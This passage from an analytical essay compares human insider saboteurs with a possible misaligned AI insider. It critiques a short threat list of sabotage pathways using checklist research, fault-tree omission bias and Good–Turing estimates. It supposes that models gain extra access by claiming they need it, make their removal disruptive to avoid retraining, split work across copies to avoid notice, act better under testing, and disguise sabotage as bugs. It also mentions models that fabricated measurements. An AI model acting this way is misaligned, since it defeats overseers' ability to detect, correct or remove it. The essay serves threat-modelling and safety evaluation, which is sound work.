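| Becoming the only one able to run a system (Childs) | Harder | Another copy has the same skills |
| Working towards one goal for years (Jia Tan, Montes) | Harder | Limited memory between tasks |
| Spoiling samples or opening a valve by hand (Bhrigu, Doel 4) | Harder | No body |
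| Sharing a prize with helpers (Tipton) | Loses its point | Copies need no payment |
| Punishing an employer for a lost role (Lloyd, Lu) | Loses its point | No known grudges |

### Motive and punishment

*AI Integrity* (2026), which concerns hidden backdoors and loyalties in AI models, lists ideology, foreign recruitment and personal grievance as the motives of human insiders. For a misaligned AI model, it lists only goals that emerged during training. This second list therefore excludes revenge as a motive for planting code like Davis Lu's, but a model with the goal of staying in place could still use the same trigger to make its removal disruptive.

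*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the analogy between human and AI insiders "precise", but the comparison is with a particular kind of human insider, one who has sincerely adopted a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals. This person seems loyal, does valuable work and passes security checks, then acts against the organisation when circumstances change.

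Few of the twelve saboteurs fit that description. Childs might, if he really believed he was protecting San Francisco's network from careless managers. Most of the others knew their employers would object. The human cases may therefore provide the least evidence about the kind of insider considered most dangerous in the survey.

The survey also concludes that no test before deployment can detect an AI insider of this kind, because it defines such an insider as one that behaves well in tests. The conclusion follows from that definition, but researchers have caught several real models misbehaving in tests, including the models that mislabelled transcripts and fabricated measurements.

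Punishment also works differently. *AI Integrity* gives criminal prosecution as the consequence for a human insider who gets caught, and retraining, modification or decommissioning for an AI model. Employers try to discourage sabotage by making staff believe they would be caught. As an AI equivalent, Martin and Mercer propose deterring outsiders who might plant or manipulate a model, but they don't propose deterring the model itself.

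If a model has an aim its developer would reject, the prospect of retraining could even give it a reason to act, since retraining might remove the aim. The prospect of prison did not stop the Akhter brothers, so the loss of prison as a deterrent may matter less for impulsive sabotage than for calculated sabotage. Google DeepMind's *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026) concludes that organisations need new defences wherever they have relied mainly on deterrence, and predicts that AI agents will act faster and collude on a larger scale than people.

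### Speed, copies and memory

Muneeb Akhter allegedly deleted about 96 databases in under an hour. An AI agent with the same login could probably do it in minutes, leaving little time for a person to read an alert and respond. Speed can also make up for a lack of knowledge. Barrett and colleagues note that an agent might try configurations until one worked, without understanding the system.

The number of copies of a model matters most for tactics that tire people or make them conspicuous. Annie Dookhan stood out in 2010 because she reported almost twice as many samples as anyone else in her laboratory. Two copies of a model could have split her total evenly without either standing out.

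AI agents' limited memory gives defenders an advantage that they lack against human insiders, at least for now. Montes memorised documents so that no guard could find them in her bag, and Jia Tan pursued one project for more than two years. An AI agent often starts a new task with no memory of the last one unless somebody has saved notes. A long plan then depends on written records that other people can read or delete. OpenAI's staff deleted such records by accident when they replaced the software store.

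But an AI model's permissions can last longer than its memory. Martin and Mercer describe how employees accumulate access over the years, often because nobody cancels their old rights when they change jobs. They suggest that an AI model could also accumulate access, by telling a manager that it cannot do its work without more. Later copies of the model would still have the extra access, even if none of them knew how the first had obtained it.

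Martin and Mercer also point out that a model's training data may include every known insider case. The court judgments and inquiry reports behind the twelve cases are mostly public, so a capable model could probably describe what Childs or Tipton did. A model could copy a method it has read about even if it doesn't think like a person.

### Small harms and large ones

None of the twelve saboteurs came close to causing a global catastrophe. Whether their tactics could contribute to one depends partly on how the harm grows.

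Some tactics do more harm when the target is more important, without taking more effort. The code that made lottery draws predictable would have worked just as well on a machine that chose which factories to inspect. Timothy Lloyd's deletion was expensive because of what the files ran, and deleting more important files would have taken no more effort. Other tactics need a new act each time to do more harm. Vipul Bhrigu had to spoil each of Heather Ames's experiments separately, so ruining a hundred laboratories would have taken roughly a hundred times the work. This limits how much harm one person can do, but running many copies of an AI model weakens that limit, provided the work is digital.

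Important systems usually have better protection, too. Suppose a saboteur has an even chance of getting past any one check. With five independent checks, the chance of getting past all of them is:

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

But if one password opens all five, the chance goes back up to 50%. Childs had that kind of access to San Francisco's network. So a tactic is more worrying at high stakes if it removes several protections at once, as destroying backups or taking sole control does. Draining a turbine's oil is less worrying in this respect, because separate systems protected the reactor.

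Past losses have been small, but future losses could be larger. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) cites a 1962 study in which people living on flood plains treated recent floods as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about. Reported losses in the 2005 study by Keeney and colleagues reached tens of millions of dollars, and treating that figure as a ceiling would be a similar mistake.

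Strigini also argues that an expert who says a product will fail less than once in a billion hours would need to have seen similar products achieve this, and hardly anyone has. An expert who says a product will fall short is easier to believe, because they have probably seen products fail. The human cases likewise give good reason to doubt a particular safeguard, since people have defeated similar ones, but they cannot show that a safeguard will hold against a worse threat.

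### The case for a short list

Every addition to a threat list leaves less time to examine the other entries. A team with 40 hours can spend five hours on each of eight pathways, but only one hour on each of 40.

Pilots have had a similar argument about cockpit checklists. The Flight Safety Foundation (1991) explained that a systems engineer would include every item needed to confirm that the aircraft is set up correctly, while a specialist in human performance would shorten the list to suit the crew. The second view has some merit, because a complete checklist is useless if the crew skips it. The NASA report *Human factors of flight-deck checklists* notes that investigators often cite the misuse or non-use of checklists as a cause of accidents or a contributing factor. Degani and Wiener (1992), in *Human Factors Of Flight-Deck Checklists*, add that the same problems occur in shipping, nuclear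 power and chemical plants.

Long lists can also distort people's sense of risk. Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, because people judge danger partly by how easily they can imagine it. Their example is early recombinant DNA research, where scientists brought up some remote risks and soon regretted it.

### The case for a broad list

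Slovic and colleagues also describe an experiment that is directly relevant to Anthropic's claim of sufficiency. They showed students a fault tree (a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches) for a car that won't start. The tree had six main branches and a seventh called "All Other Problems", and the students estimated what share of failures belonged to each.

Other students saw a tree with three of the six branches removed. Students with the full tree had put 7.8% of failures under "other". For one of the shortened trees, that share should have risen to 46.8%, because "other" now had to cover faults in the starting and ignition systems as well as mischief, but it only doubled. The students mostly assigned failures from the removed branches to the branches they could still see.

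Professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as laypeople. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start in the first place.

Anthropic's estimate of harm through undescribed routes works like an "All Other Problems" branch. The students saw such a branch, and it did not make them think of what was missing. Anthropic's remark that other pathways exist might not help its readers think of them either. Its researchers have thought about AI sabotage for much longer than the students had thought about cars, but the mechanics also had more experience than the students and still overlooked what was missing.

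*Fault trees*, the original paper on the experiment, reports that people also judged a branch more important when it was split in two. Anthropic divides sabotage of safety research into diffuse and targeted pathways. There are good reasons for this division, but it may lead readers to give safety research more weight than they otherwise would.

An omission is safe only if everything omitted adds up to little. Strigini says that engineers who prune a fault tree have to choose events whose *total* probability is low. Suppose each of eight listed pathways contributes 10 units of risk, and 40 omitted ones contribute one unit each. Each omission looks minor beside a listed pathway, but together they account for:

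40 ÷ (80 + 40) ≈ 33%

Adding more entries of the same kind to a threat list will not always improve it. In *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles*, Rising and Leveson reviewed the usual methods for finding hazards in rockets. These methods mainly identify parts that might break, but most modern launch accidents resulted from design errors or other causes unrelated to the reliability of parts. An engineer could have listed every part and still missed those causes. Anthropic's list has a similar weakness if it covers only harmful outcomes, because a model that makes itself indispensable may cause no visible harm until someone tries to remove it.

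The two sides are partly talking about different documents. A pilot works through a checklist before every flight, often in a hurry, while people writing a risk report have months. Anthropic could keep a short list for detailed analysis and also publish a much longer inventory, with a sentence or two on why each remaining route seems unlikely or already covered. Monitoring staff would not need to read the inventory every day, but outside reviewers could use it to judge whether the routes left off the short list pose little risk in total.

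### Estimating what is still missing

A statistical method can sometimes estimate how much a list of types leaves out. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, developed it for animals and credited the central formula to Alan Turing. If someone has observed a random sample of animals, the chance that the next one belongs to a new species is approximately:

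number of species seen exactly once ÷ number of animals observed

This is the Good–Turing estimate. If the observations are put in a random order, the last one is a new species only if that species appears nowhere else in the sample. The share of observations that are the only one of their species therefore indicates how often new species are still turning up.

The same calculation works for sabotage. Here are 20 invented cases, which we will suppose are a random sample:

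| Type of sabotage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Deleted data | 8 |
| Falsified records | 5 |
| Planted code | 3 |
| Locked-out colleagues | 2 |
| Damaged machinery | 1 |
| Slanted advice | 1 |

Two types appear exactly once, so the chance that the next case is of a new type is about 2 ÷ 20, or 10%.

The estimate depends on how finely we divide the types. If the two lockouts count as different types, because one saboteur changed passwords and the other disabled accounts, four types appear once and the estimate doubles to 20%. If damaged machinery and slanted advice count as one type, no type appears once and the estimate falls to zero. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about text, where counting paraphrases as separate items inflates the estimate.

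A small sample is also a problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee about how far the estimate can be from the truth. For *N* independent random observations, the error will be no larger than the following amount at least 95% of the time:

1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln 80 ÷ *N*)

With 12 cases, the guaranteed margin of error is about 1.55. A probability can't be wrong by more than 1, so the guarantee provides no information. Reducing the margin to ten percentage points would take about 2,600 cases. The guarantee covers the worst possible circumstances, so the actual error is usually smaller, but 12 cases are clearly too few.

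### Why the twelve cases cannot supply the number

Even 2,600 cases would not help if they were picked for variety, as the twelve here were. If each of the twelve counts as its own type, the formula gives 12 ÷ 12, or a 100% chance that the next case will be of a new type. That result reflects only the decision not to include two similar cases, since choosing two of each type would have given 0%.

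The method in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) requires a record of how many users encountered each software bug. It fails for a curated list with one entry per bug, and for public archives, where most bugs appear once regardless of how many people they affected. An archive covering many versions of a program also mixes different populations. Court records of sabotage have all these faults, including mixed populations, since the twelve cases span the 1980s to 2025.

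The estimate also does not account for severity. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note that it counts a crash on the sign-in screen the same as a cosmetic glitch. Anthropic could not tell from a 10% chance of a new type of sabotage whether that type was likely to be trivial or catastrophic.

A more basic difficulty is that even a perfect random sample of human sabotage would estimate only the chance that the next human saboteur does something new, not the chance that an AI model does. The same limit exists in software testing. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applied the estimate to automated testing, in which a program generates inputs to look for bugs. As Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas explain, the result describes what the testing program is likely to find next, which may differ greatly from what users will encounter.

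AI developers can collect a much better sample of their own. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) extend the method to AI agents in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. A developer draws tasks at random from realistic use, records each failure and checks whether it is new. The procedure then calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next task will produce a new kind of failure. The developer can recalculate the limit after every task and stop testing once it is low enough, without invalidating the result. On real coding sessions, the procedure gave tighter limits than simpler versions of the Good–Turing estimate. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies similar reasoning to situations that a system has met too rarely to handle reliably.

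One of the definitions of a new failure suggested by Li and colleagues would suit threat lists well. It counts a failure as new if the developer's existing precautions would not deal with it. With this definition, Anthropic could check how far its safeguards reach beyond the eight pathways by counting how often real misbehaviour falls outside them.

The count would still include only failures that somebody recognised. If a model's sabotage looked like an ordinary bug, an evaluator might record it as a known type of mistake, and the estimate would fall when it should have risen. A model that behaved better during testing than in real use would cause a similar error. Sampling from real use would reduce the second problem, but the evaluator would still have to tell sabotage from a bug.
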